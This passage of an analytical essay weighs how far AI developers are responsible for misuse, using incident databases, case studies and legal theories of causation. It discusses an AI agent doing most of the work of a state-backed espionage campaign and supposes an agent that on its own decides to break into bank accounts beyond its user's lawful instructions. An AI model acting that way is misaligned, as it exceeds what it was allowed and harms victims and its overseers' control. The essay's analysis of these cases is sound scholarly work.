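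Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point with *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In early 2024, they and their collaborators judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual sexual images. The software estimate needs regular updating because models have since become much better at programming.

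### A model is not yet a use

A developer can reply that a model on its own harms nobody. An attacker needs access to it and may also need other tools, skill, a target and a way to reach the target. An attack can fail for lack of any of these, and the developer supplies only the model.

A similar argument about hardware shows how weak this reply can be. According to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher was counted as "non-weapons" work in debate at Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school, because the university had not built any weapons onto it. But mounting a gun on a military vehicle is a short and foreseeable step. Developers have to show both that steps remain and that those steps are difficult.

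Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to showing this in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, may read exactly like an ordinary message from a colleague. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. A propagandist can also ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing later. In biology, they say, the dangerous information is already online, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the cells without catching the disease, and spreading it. They conclude that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody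 can use for bad things, and that most defences should be outside the model, in email filters for example.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They first included sexual images made without consent, but later corrected this because a model has no way to detect whether the person shown agreed, so a developer can only block all sexual images. They think that is a worthwhile sacrifice, but that blocking all emails would be absurd. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

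The essay explains where defences work, not how much an attacker still has to do. A phisher with a convincing email needs only a fake web page and some addresses, which criminals had long before language models. A model can leave a user one easy step from harm even when it lacks the context that makes the request harmful.

Narayanan and Kapoor still say that developers should, morally, bear some of society's costs from harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. This reasoning comes close to the argument's conclusion without relying on the applied step. It would apply to the companies that sell access to models, but not to the academics whose published methods those companies used, unless the academics shared the profits.

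In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improving AI methods from building applications and from adopting them. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly because they have to change how people work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this argument in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace.

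Kapoor and Narayanan say that misuse does not follow the same path. In their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who wanted stronger government action, they note that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". If they are right, the makers lose the protection that a long applied step would give them. Their case against alarm about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can prepare.

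Their 2025 essay also contains an idea that supports the second premise. It describes progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. That is close to saying that each rung shortens the applied step. The essay adds that the effort has not fallen in the same way where mistakes have serious consequences, as with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. But most of a criminal's mistakes do him little harm. A hospital cannot use a tool that fails one time in ten, while a fraudster can make a living from one that fails 99 times in a hundred. Unreliability therefore slows this kind of crime much less than it slows good applications. It would slow a would-be bioterrorist more than a fraudster, since someone who makes a mistake with a dangerous germ may catch it.

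### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a division of control in which the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, which it can change along the way. The agent can also call on other AI systems and act directly, for instance by making a payment. Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with firms whose agents do something unexpected, but the same division of control helps a user with a criminal goal.

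A phisher with an AI agent may no longer have to do each job himself. The agent can look up a company's staff, write to each of them, set up the fake login page and try the stolen passwords. Because it supplies much of the skill and many of the tools, the user needs little more than access to it and a bad purpose. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent for most of the work in a spying campaign.

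Agents also weaken the argument from missing context. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the steps in such an attack need not be malicious in themselves, and that the harm comes from how the attacker combines them, in code the model never receives. When an agent plans and carries out the whole attack, its working record shows how the steps are combined, and a developer running the agent as a service can check that record. Attackers can still hide their purpose by spreading the work over several accounts or describing it as an authorised security test. A model cannot verify such a description, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety still holds, but it does less to excuse the developer.

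How far general-purpose models remove the applied step depends on the task. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much computer crime is easy to check, since a password either works or it doesn't, but inventing a new kind of weapon is open-ended. Physical work also remains an obstacle. An agent may be able to order laboratory supplies, but the supplier can refuse the order, and someone still needs a laboratory and the skill to handle what arrives.

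### Method, model and service

The second premise is most accurate for a hosted service, where the company provides the computing power, the interface and, increasingly, the tools, so the user supplies only an instruction. Someone with only the model must also supply a computer and the software to run it, and someone with only a published method must first train a model.

Two things complicate this order. A user who downloads a model can fine-tune its refusals away, so the bare model may be the quicker route to harm when the service blocks a request. A method can also move closer to harm after publication. In 2021 Microsoft researchers published low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes large models with less computing power by training a small set of added numbers. Few people then had a large model to fine-tune. Once companies had released powerful image models, hobbyists used the technique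 to make the 15-minute fakes of particular people. Its inventors had done nothing more by then, so it makes sense to judge them by what they could have foreseen in 2021.

When different organisations provide the method, the model and the service, each can blame another for harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the report that popularised the term "foundation model", found that responsibility was hard to assign between a model's provider and the firms building on it, and that providers had no mechanism for learning about downstream harms. Reed and colleagues describe a similar split in knowledge. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how it is used, and its users are unaware of those weaknesses.

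Much of this disappears when one company invents the method, trains the model and runs the service, as the largest AI companies often do. The company knows the model's weaknesses, can study how people use it and receives complaints directly. It cannot say that others took the applied step, because its own employees took it. Politi's division of duties within a group may still relieve an individual scientist there, but not the company. However, inventing the method does not make the company responsible for what a rival builds with it, just as it would not make a university responsible.

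Companies sometimes describe the service itself as research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. In January 2025 it used the same phrase for Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, which it offered first to American subscribers paying $200 a month. The description may be sincere, because developers do learn things from the public that they cannot learn in a laboratory. But on the OECD's definitions, testing a new product to improve it is experimental development, not basic research. The label also does not lengthen the applied step, because people could use ChatGPT as easily as if OpenAI had called it a finished product. Altman said that it had passed a million users within five days.

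In medicine, calling something research adds to the duties of the people running it. A company testing a new drug must get the volunteers' consent, watch for harm and stop the trial if the drug proves dangerous. A research preview could meet a similar standard if the company limited who could join, monitored what they did and closed it when things went wrong. OpenAI could have shut ChatGPT down at any time, but it let in almost anyone who signed up, and the people those users might deceive or impersonate had not consented.

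## What recorded cases of misuse show

Records of misuse can show how much work a wrongdoer still had to do after getting access to a model. Public databases hold thousands of AI incidents, usually with a news story or two for each. They give a rough idea of how common misuse is, but they seldom show what the wrongdoer added. The larger developers publish fuller accounts of a few cases they caught themselves.

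### What the incident databases count

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. They pooled the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor of news reports. After merging duplicates and dropping reports where nobody had yet been harmed, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. In 2,230 of these, an organisation that supplied or used the AI system files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. They kept the 1,901 incidents for which such a company had filed both before and after the incident.

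Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled the incidents using a written codebook that separates intended use from misuse. For each incident, it stated what the provider presents the system as being for, then judged whether the harmful use fitted that purpose. Harm from a system's errors or bias in ordinary use counts as intended use. Any use that departs from the purpose counts as misuse, even if the system worked exactly as designed. Claude also recorded whether the deployer, a user, or a third party such as a fraudster was responsible for the misuse, but did not judge whether the provider should have foreseen it. Following the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses the system under their own authority for more than personal ends, so a gang that sells faked sexual pictures is a deployer, but a man who fakes one of a former girlfriend is a private user.

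This test suits a driver-assistance system better than a chatbot. Providers present chatbots as suitable for almost anything, so nearly every request fits, and the coder has to rely on the harm the user intended. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) also considers the user's aim, defining dual use as the malicious reuse of work that was developed without harmful intent. It excludes tools whose main use is harmful. A "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, would be excluded. If the app runs on an open image model, a customer who makes a fake nude is using the app as intended, but the app's maker is misusing the model.

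Allmendinger and colleagues do not publish the overall split between intended use and misuse. Their nearest figure is for a risk category called "malicious actors and misuse", which covers influence operations and mass surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and targeted manipulation, including sexual fakes. This category accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%), but only 8% of the 1,901. Much of the drop occurs because the records for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents, almost half, name no organisation as either supplier or user of the AI. Those records don't show whose model was used or how much work the wrongdoer added.

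The category also matches misuse imperfectly. It includes mass surveillance by governments using systems built for that purpose. The codebook files attacks on an AI system under security, so the category leaves out an April 2026 case in which hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. The authors say only that a user or a third party was responsible for the misuse in most fraud and manipulation incidents.

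Allmendinger and colleagues' main finding is that in 950 of the 1,901 incidents, just under half, the company had not named that kind of harm in its risk disclosures either before the incident or in its next filing. It had named the harm both times in 845 incidents, only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in seven. Companies had disclosed the kind of harm before or after the incident for 67% of system failures, 58% of fraud and manipulation cases, 3% of disinformation and surveillance cases, and 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public debate. The researchers suggest that companies warn investors about harms that might cost the company money, and scam victims rarely have a way to make the supplier pay. Even so, the number of companies naming cyberattacks and weapons as an AI risk rose from one at the end of 2022 to 45% of companies in the third quarter of 2026.

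These numbers are a poor measure of how often people misuse general-purpose models. The databases depend on journalists, who write more about large companies and English-speaking countries, and they include allegations as well as established facts. The 1,901 incidents cover only companies that file with the SEC, which leaves out OpenAI, although it appears in more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. When a firm's product uses another company's general-purpose model, the study links the incident to that firm and not to the model's developer. In a check of 100 incidents, the labels assigned by the model used in the study closely matched a human coder's, but the study reports no separate figure for the misuse label. The databases also count a continuing episode once, however many victims it has, so a million forged pictures could count as one incident, the same as a single forged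 letter.

Li (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Most arose from how people used the system rather than from a technical fault, and harmed someone other than the user. This is consistent with misuse by strangers, but "use" here includes careless as well as malicious use.

### A drug-design model pointed at poisons

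One case from 2021 was a test rather than actual misuse, and it involved a narrow model. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked at a company that used a generative model to design medicines, with software that marked down molecules it predicted to be toxic. Ahead of an arms control conference, the team reversed that part of the scoring. In under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the system produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* adds that the team used publicly available data and that the molecules included the nerve agent VX.

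Nobody made any of the molecules. The team published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational detail. They showed how easily people who understood the model could turn it to harmful use. They did not show that the new structures were poisonous, because they predicted toxicity but did not measure it. A person with the list would still have to obtain controlled ingredients, make the substance safely, test it and find a way to use it. Chemists have known the structure of VX for decades, and anyone able to make a new nerve agent could probably have made VX, so the list saved a would-be poisoner little work.

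The case is a useful contrast because the developers built the model for a specific, beneficial use, not as a general-purpose tool or as basic research. It was still easy to redirect, but that took chemists with their own software, whereas anyone can redirect a general-purpose model by typing an instruction.

### Sexual images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which at the end of 2025 also owned the social network X. Users of X could publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph that someone else had posted, and Grok would post the result. Many asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.62 million image posts that Grok made between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. It estimated that about 3.0 million were photorealistic sexualised images, roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of these showed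 people who looked like children (margin of error 17,000 to 30,000). These figures appear in *Doe v. xAI*, an essay about one of the lawsuits over the images, which carries ChatGPT's byline in Hetzscholdt (2026).

Researchers can judge from a picture whether it is sexualised, but not whether the person in it is real or agreed to it, so the estimate of 3.0 million will include some invented people and users' own photographs. Even if only a small fraction of the pictures showed real people who had not agreed, there would still be a very large number of victims.

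The user had to supply only a photograph and a sentence, and the photograph was often already on X. Grok made the picture and published it. The company had more control than in any of the other cases, because it ran the model, the service and the network on which the pictures spread, and the requests and pictures were public. It could have introduced its January restrictions before Christmas. On 9 January X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and the following week it said that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

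Open-weight image models can produce the same kind of picture with a little more work by the user and much less control by the developer. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found that 15 minutes of fine-tuning is enough to copy a particular person's likeness. They counted almost 35,000 model variants that do this, all available for anyone to download, and almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% depicted women. Some showed celebrities and others showed Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Anyone who downloads a variant can skip the fine-tuning. The developer of the original model cannot see any of this or take the files back, although a site that hosts the variants can remove them. Civitai, which hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025.

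### Two influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and one that appeared to be run from Iran. The Russian group had set up a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and controlled it through an invented person. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the organisation's local employees seem to have had no idea whom they were working for and did their research in good faith. OpenAI said these employees produced most of the organisation's original content (*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, The Straits Times, 2026).

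The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread far enough to draw official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they boasted that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish news story about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest denying entry to Bandera's admirers. The deception in Peru depended on people impersonating officials, and ChatGPT's clearest role was in writing the report afterwards. The reports are also poor evidence of success,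 since OpenAI found that the operators had claimed credit for events they had not caused.

The Iranian group relied on the model more. The group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The group also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which few people read.

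OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier. That conclusion favors OpenAI, since the operators used its product. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar group would have struggled to write a few years earlier. Linvill's point fits the Iranian articles, while OpenAI's fits the Russian think tank, where Spanish-speaking researchers were doing the writing.

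A third operation, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, fell between these. The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. A former American intelligence official writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that much of the institute's academic work seems to have been copied from real scholars, and that it listed experts who had never heard of it. ChatGPT supplied the social media posts, but copying the papers required no AI.

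OpenAI could read what the operators typed, including reports describing their own plans, and could close their accounts. It does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the Russians had used it anyway. Closing the accounts did not shut down the think tank or remove the articles, and closing accounts does not always end an operation's access to AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff that also ran models on its own computers, where no outside developer could see them.

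### A spying campaign run largely by an agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state that was trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the agent did up to 90% of the work of breaking in. People chose the targets and approved a few important decisions in each attack.

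The attackers first had to build a system that connected the agent to hacking tools, most of them freely available, and divided each attack into small jobs. Building it took skill, but they could reuse it for each new target. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

In October 2025, a month before Anthropic published its account, OpenAI said it saw no evidence that attackers were getting new offensive capabilities from its models (IT Brew, 2025). The two companies' findings are compatible, because Claude used known techniques to do work that would otherwise have taken a team of experienced hackers. Whether attackers gain new techniques or only extra labour may not matter much to victims, since extra labour lets attackers reach many more targets with the techniques they already have.

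Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Anthropic had an unusually good view because the agent's work ran through its servers. Over about ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. It later added automatic checks for similar behaviour, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. But the break-in was already under way, and some of the intruders had got in.

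Developers notice misuse late partly because a single request can look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns in an account's activity rather than judging messages one at a time, and a pattern appears only after someone has sent several messages.

### Llama in military hands

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot from an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help with intelligence and operational decisions. They said it beat some other models, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put the chatbot into service.

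This was a modest adaptation. The researchers got the chatbot's language ability from Llama, and creating that ability themselves would have cost far more than the fine-tuning did. Any military value the chatbot had would depend on the army's own data and on officers using it. China could also have built a chatbot on one of its own models, so the gain from using Llama was even smaller.

Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company called the Chinese researchers' use of Llama unauthorised. It had no practical way to enforce the licence against people who already had the files, and it learned of the project because the researchers had published a paper. Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. A count that defines misuse by the provider's purpose would therefore include a military chatbot built on Llama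 by the Chinese researchers but exclude a similar one built by an American defence agency.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers can still be used for military work. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes an operation linked to Iran that used Claude to help target American naval forces, and AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) mentions a China-based actor whose use of Claude concerned Taiwan's air defences. In those cases Anthropic could see the work and stop it. With Llama, Meta could have controlled only the original release.

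### How much was left to do

The table gives the same four points for each case. "Long", "short" and "none" describe how much work remained before anyone could come to harm.

| Case | Layer the wrongdoer used | What had to be added | What the model contributed | What the developer could see or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design test, 2021 | A narrow model, run by its own developers | Long: making, testing and delivering a poison | Candidate structures, some already known | Everything in its own test, nothing in a copy built elsewhere |
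| Grok images, 2025–26 | Service | None: a photograph and a sentence | The whole picture, and its publication | Every request and picture; it could block them |
| Image models of particular people | Open-weight model | Short: 20 pictures and 15 minutes, then nothing for later users | The ability to draw anybody | Nothing after release; a hosting site could remove files |
| Russian campaign | Service | Long: a think tank, staff, impersonation | Forged documents, scripts and reports to superiors | Everything typed; it could close accounts |
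| Iranian campaign | Service | Long: false identities and months of pitching to editors | Convincing English and much of the routine writing | Everything typed; it could close accounts |
| Spying campaign | Service, through an agent | Long to prepare, then short for each target | Most of the labour of breaking in | The agent's work, though some attacks had succeeded |
| Llama chatbot | Open-weight model | Long: military data, testing and adoption by an army | General command of language | Nothing after release |

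By this measure, one of the seven cases had no applied step and another had a short one. In the spying campaign, the step was long at first and short afterwards. In the other four cases it was still long. No wrongdoer in the table trained their own model from a published method, which would have been the longest route.

Whether an applied step remained depends on which work one counts. ChatGPT could already write a forged document or polish an article, so the Russians and Iranians needed no further research or engineering to produce the text. They still had to do the older work of deception, inventing people and getting others to trust them. A developer who cites that work as an excuse is pointing to the wrongdoer's effort rather than to anything unfinished in the model.

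Counting harmful acts instead of cases changes the result more. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles in fifteen months, while Grok posted about 3.0 million sexualised images in eleven days. If even one in a hundred of those images showed a real person who had not agreed, Grok posted about 30,000 harmful images, none of which involved an applied step.

The published cases probably also overstate how much work misuse takes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes its examples as the most notable and novel rather than typical. That choice favours organised groups with elaborate plans over a man misusing a photograph of someone he knows. Only one case of misuse in the report, which involved copying a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models.

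## Whether a later wrongdoer breaks the chain of causation

One of the basic researcher's excuses is that when a later person freely decides to do harm, that person causes it, and whoever made it possible does not. General-purpose models have shortened the work between the developer and the harm, but the user still chooses to do it. A man who asks an image model for a sexual picture of a woman he knows, for example, freely chooses to wrong her. This excuse might therefore survive even where no applied step remains.

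### But-for causes

An act is a *but-for cause* of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts in Britain and the United States usually begin with this test. If the man could not have made the picture any other way, the company's release of its model is a but-for cause of the picture, but so are the method paper, the man's electricity supply and his parents' first meeting.

The test therefore makes far too many people responsible. MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy course notes, *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, give the example of a waiter who lays a knife on a table. If a diner picks it up and stabs someone, the waiter's act was necessary for the stabbing, but nobody would say that he caused it. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), imagines a doctor who carelessly fails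 to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The resulting child grows up and murders someone, and the doctor is surely not responsible for it. Honoré adds that people could no longer call their successes or failures their own, since a student's exam result would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

Courts therefore also ask which but-for causes are close enough to the harm, or of the right kind, to make someone responsible. Lawyers call this "legal" or "proximate" causation.

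### Hart and Honoré's principle

The best-known answer comes from H. L. A. Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) explains that they first studied how people pick out "the cause" in everyday life, then argued that judges do much the same. They found two principles. First, people pick what is abnormal, so they blame a fire on a short circuit and not on the oxygen in the room, unless the fire broke out in a laboratory that was supposed to contain no oxygen. Second, people pick deliberate human choices. For Hart and Honoré, "the free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being", done to exploit a situation that an earlier event created, ends that event's causal connection with the result, even when the later act was likely.

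American lawyers call the intervening agent's act a superseding cause. Michael Moore's *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the conditions that English-speaking courts have set for such an act to break the chain of causation. The agent must act after the defendant and for reasons the defendant did not supply. The act must be seriously wrong, which usually means that the agent intended the harm. The agent must not have been forced to act, and must not be a small child, insane or very drunk.

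Britain's highest court relied on the principle in *Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had handed a man a syringe of heroin, and the man injected himself and died. The judges held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions.

One exception Hart and Honoré allowed covers people who provide an "opportunity, known to be commonly exploited, for doing harm". Under it, someone who leaves a car unlocked where thieves are common is partly responsible if it is stolen, even though the thief acted freely. One worry in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes is that whether the opportunity counts depends partly on whether it was negligent to provide it, yet one reason for tracing causes was to find out who had been negligent.

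Inducement is another exception. Someone who bribes or persuades another person to do harm gives the other person a reason to do it, and remains causally connected to the result.

Sometimes the earlier person had a duty to guard against exactly what the later person did. In a 1970 case, young offenders damaged some yachts after the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for prisons, had taken them to the seaside. A draft entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, also titled *Causation in the Law*, uses the case to show that predictable wrongdoing by people in someone's charge may not break the chain. Honoré notes that in ordinary speech we would say such a guardian failed to prevent the harm rather than caused it.

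The draft on Gardner's site argues that these limits rest partly on a judgment about fairness, that people carry more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they only give them a chance to do. If so, we cannot use the principle to show, on causal grounds alone, that a developer has nothing to do with a stranger's crime, and somebody has to decide which risks a developer should carry.

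### The image example

The man with the photograph meets every condition on Moore's list. He acts last, for his own reasons, knowing what he is doing. Under Hart and Honoré's general rule, his act therefore breaks the causal chain from everyone before him, including the researchers who wrote the method paper, the staff who trained the model and the managers who released it.

This rule is very generous to the company. It doesn't matter under the rule how much work the man had to do, because a one-sentence request is as free and deliberate as a government's six-year weapons programme. It also doesn't matter whether the earlier work was basic or applied. If a later person's free choice were the only thing that excused basic researchers, it would also excuse the makers of general-purpose models.

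The exception for opportunities separates researchers who publish a technique from companies that release a model. When researchers first publish a technique for generating images, people do not yet commonly use it to make sexual fakes, and anyone who wanted to would have to train a model first. A company that releases a capable image model today knows that many people will misuse it in this way. The Grok case is the clearest example, because within days xAI could see people exploiting the opportunity it was providing.

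Removing the applied step therefore weakens this excuse, but only indirectly. Misuse that becomes easy usually becomes common, and common misuse brings the developer within the exception. The same reasoning can eventually apply to authors. Someone who published a refinement in 2026 for copying real people's likenesses would know much more about its likely use than the inventors of low-rank adaptation did in 2021.

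The other two exceptions apply to fewer people. Inducement covers the maker of a "nudify" app who advertises it for undressing women, but not a company that sells a general image tool. The duty-to-guard exception applies only if developers owe such a duty to the people in the photographs, which the principle does not settle.

The man posted the picture so that others would see it, so their free choice to share it arguably does not break the chain of causation between his post and the harm that sharing does. Moore records an old maxim that no harm is too remote if the wrongdoer intended it.

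### Courts and the principle

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, argues that the "free, deliberate and informed" test does not explain what criminal courts decide. Someone who holds a hostage in front of him during a shoot-out can be responsible for the hostage's death even though a police officer fired the fatal shot. The officer's act is voluntary enough for the victim's family to win damages for negligence, yet criminal courts do not let it break the chain. The man who died in *Kennedy* was an addict craving his next dose, so he is a poor example of someone choosing freely.

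The article's most difficult case is *Wallace*. A woman poured acid over a former lover as he slept, leaving him in constant pain and permanently disfigured. He moved to Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia. Doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and that his request was considered and lasting, and they gave him a lethal injection. His decision was clearly deliberate and informed. The trial judge ruled that there was no murder case to answer, but the Court of Appeal said that a jury should decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life because of his injuries. The jury acquitted her of murder but convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

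The article concludes that courts weigh several factors, including whether the outcome was foreseeable and whether the defendant created the kind of risk the law was trying to prevent. On that view, a criminal's free choice protects a developer less than Hart and Honoré's rule suggests, and much depends on what the developer could foresee. *Wallace* is imperfect evidence for applying this view to developers, though, because the defendant had committed a terrible crime and the later actors were not wrongdoers.

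### When the AI agent chooses the means

Suppose instead that a user asks an AI agent to raise money quickly, and the agent decides on its own to break into bank accounts. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses cases like this, in which an agent goes beyond its lawful instructions and commits a crime. The user acted freely but didn't know what the agent would do. The agent chose the harmful means, but the law treats it as property, not as a person who can be responsible. No person made a free and informed choice to do harm, so under Hart and Honoré's rule nothing breaks the chain between the developer and the theft.

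Hart and Honoré let a coincidence break the chain of causation only if it was very unlikely and independent of the earlier act. In one of their examples, a man punches another, and a tree then happens to fall on the victim. This exception does not cover a developer who argues that an agent's behaviour was a freak event. An agent that finds its own way to a goal is doing what its developer built it to do, so its choice of method is not independent of the developer's work, even if the method surprises everyone.

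Oddly, then, a developer has a causal excuse when a criminal uses its agent to rob a bank, but not when the agent robs the bank without being asked. The developer may still have other excuses. Krook describes the *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for cases where a machine acts in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee or control, so that nobody seems to be responsible. But this gap arises from a lack of foresight and control, and the causal connection remains.

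Krook's main concern is agents that hire people through online job platforms, where a human act does come between the agent's decision and the harm. That act does not break the chain if the hired person thinks he is delivering an ordinary parcel, because it is not informed, but it probably does if he knows the parcel contains stolen goods.

### Causation by degrees

So far, an earlier act has either counted as a cause or not. Some philosophers think causal contribution comes in degrees. If so, the method paper might contribute a little to the fake picture, the release more and the man most, and no single act would have to end everyone else's responsibility.

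Moore defends a view of this kind and finds support for it in the law. Courts ask whether a contribution was "substantial", and in civil cases they sometimes divide liability partly by the strength of each defendant's causal connection to the harm. The idea works well when several factories pollute one river, because we can measure how much each discharged.

It is harder to compare how much a paper and a request each contribute to a harm. The draft on Gardner's site describes two proposals for measuring contribution. Under the first, which it traces to the philosopher David Lewis, an act contributes more if a small change to it would have made a bigger difference to the result. The man scores highly because adding the words "fully clothed" to his request would have produced a harmless picture. The company also scores highly because a modest change to its filters would have produced a refusal.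 Its contribution can therefore be about as large as the man's, even though it acted months earlier. The second proposal compares how probable each act made the outcome.

An older theory also uses probability, but to decide whether something is a cause at all. In 1886 the physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed that an act causes a harm only if it significantly raises the chance of that harm. In Honoré's example, someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to go along a canal and falls in. Blocking the path raised the chance of that accident. But if someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane and dies when it crashes, the delay did not significantly raise the chance of dying in a crash.

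Honoré also gives the main objection. If a passer-by deliberately pushes the walker into the canal, most people would attribute the injury to the passer-by, even though the blocked path raised the chance of a fall. Likewise, a release can make fakes much more likely, but the man's choice still seems to matter in a way that the probability does not capture.

Other objections apply to any claim that causation comes in degrees. A factor seems to be either necessary for a result or not, and the same goes for being sufficient. Honoré notes that critics think talk of larger and smaller contributions relies on this yes-or-no idea of a cause without replacing it. In practice, common-law courts mostly use degree to set a threshold, and anyone above it can be liable for all of the damages.

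The draft on Gardner's site also warns against treating causal contribution as a fixed amount to be shared out. If one man pays another to kill his enemy, the killer contributes as much to the death as he would have if nobody had paid him. Likewise, the wickedness of the man with the photograph doesn't by itself make the company's contribution smaller.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Developers often say that holding back a model would achieve nothing, because a competitor would soon release a similar one. Suppose three developers have released similar models, and a man has a 0.90 chance of making a harmful fake within a year. If any one developer had held back, the man would probably have used one of the other two, and the chance would have been 0.88.

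He makes the fake with the first developer's model, but he almost certainly would have made it without that model. Assuming that a release never prevents a fake, only 0.02 of the 0.90 chance of a fake depends on the first developer, so the probability that the release was a but-for cause is about one in 45. Civil courts require a probability of more than one half, so under the but-for test the first developer did not cause the harm. The same reasoning would have cleared the developer of either of the other models if he had used that one instead. Yet if none of the three had released a model, the chance of a fake might have been only 0.10. Together they raised it by 0.80, but under the but-for test none of them caused the harm.

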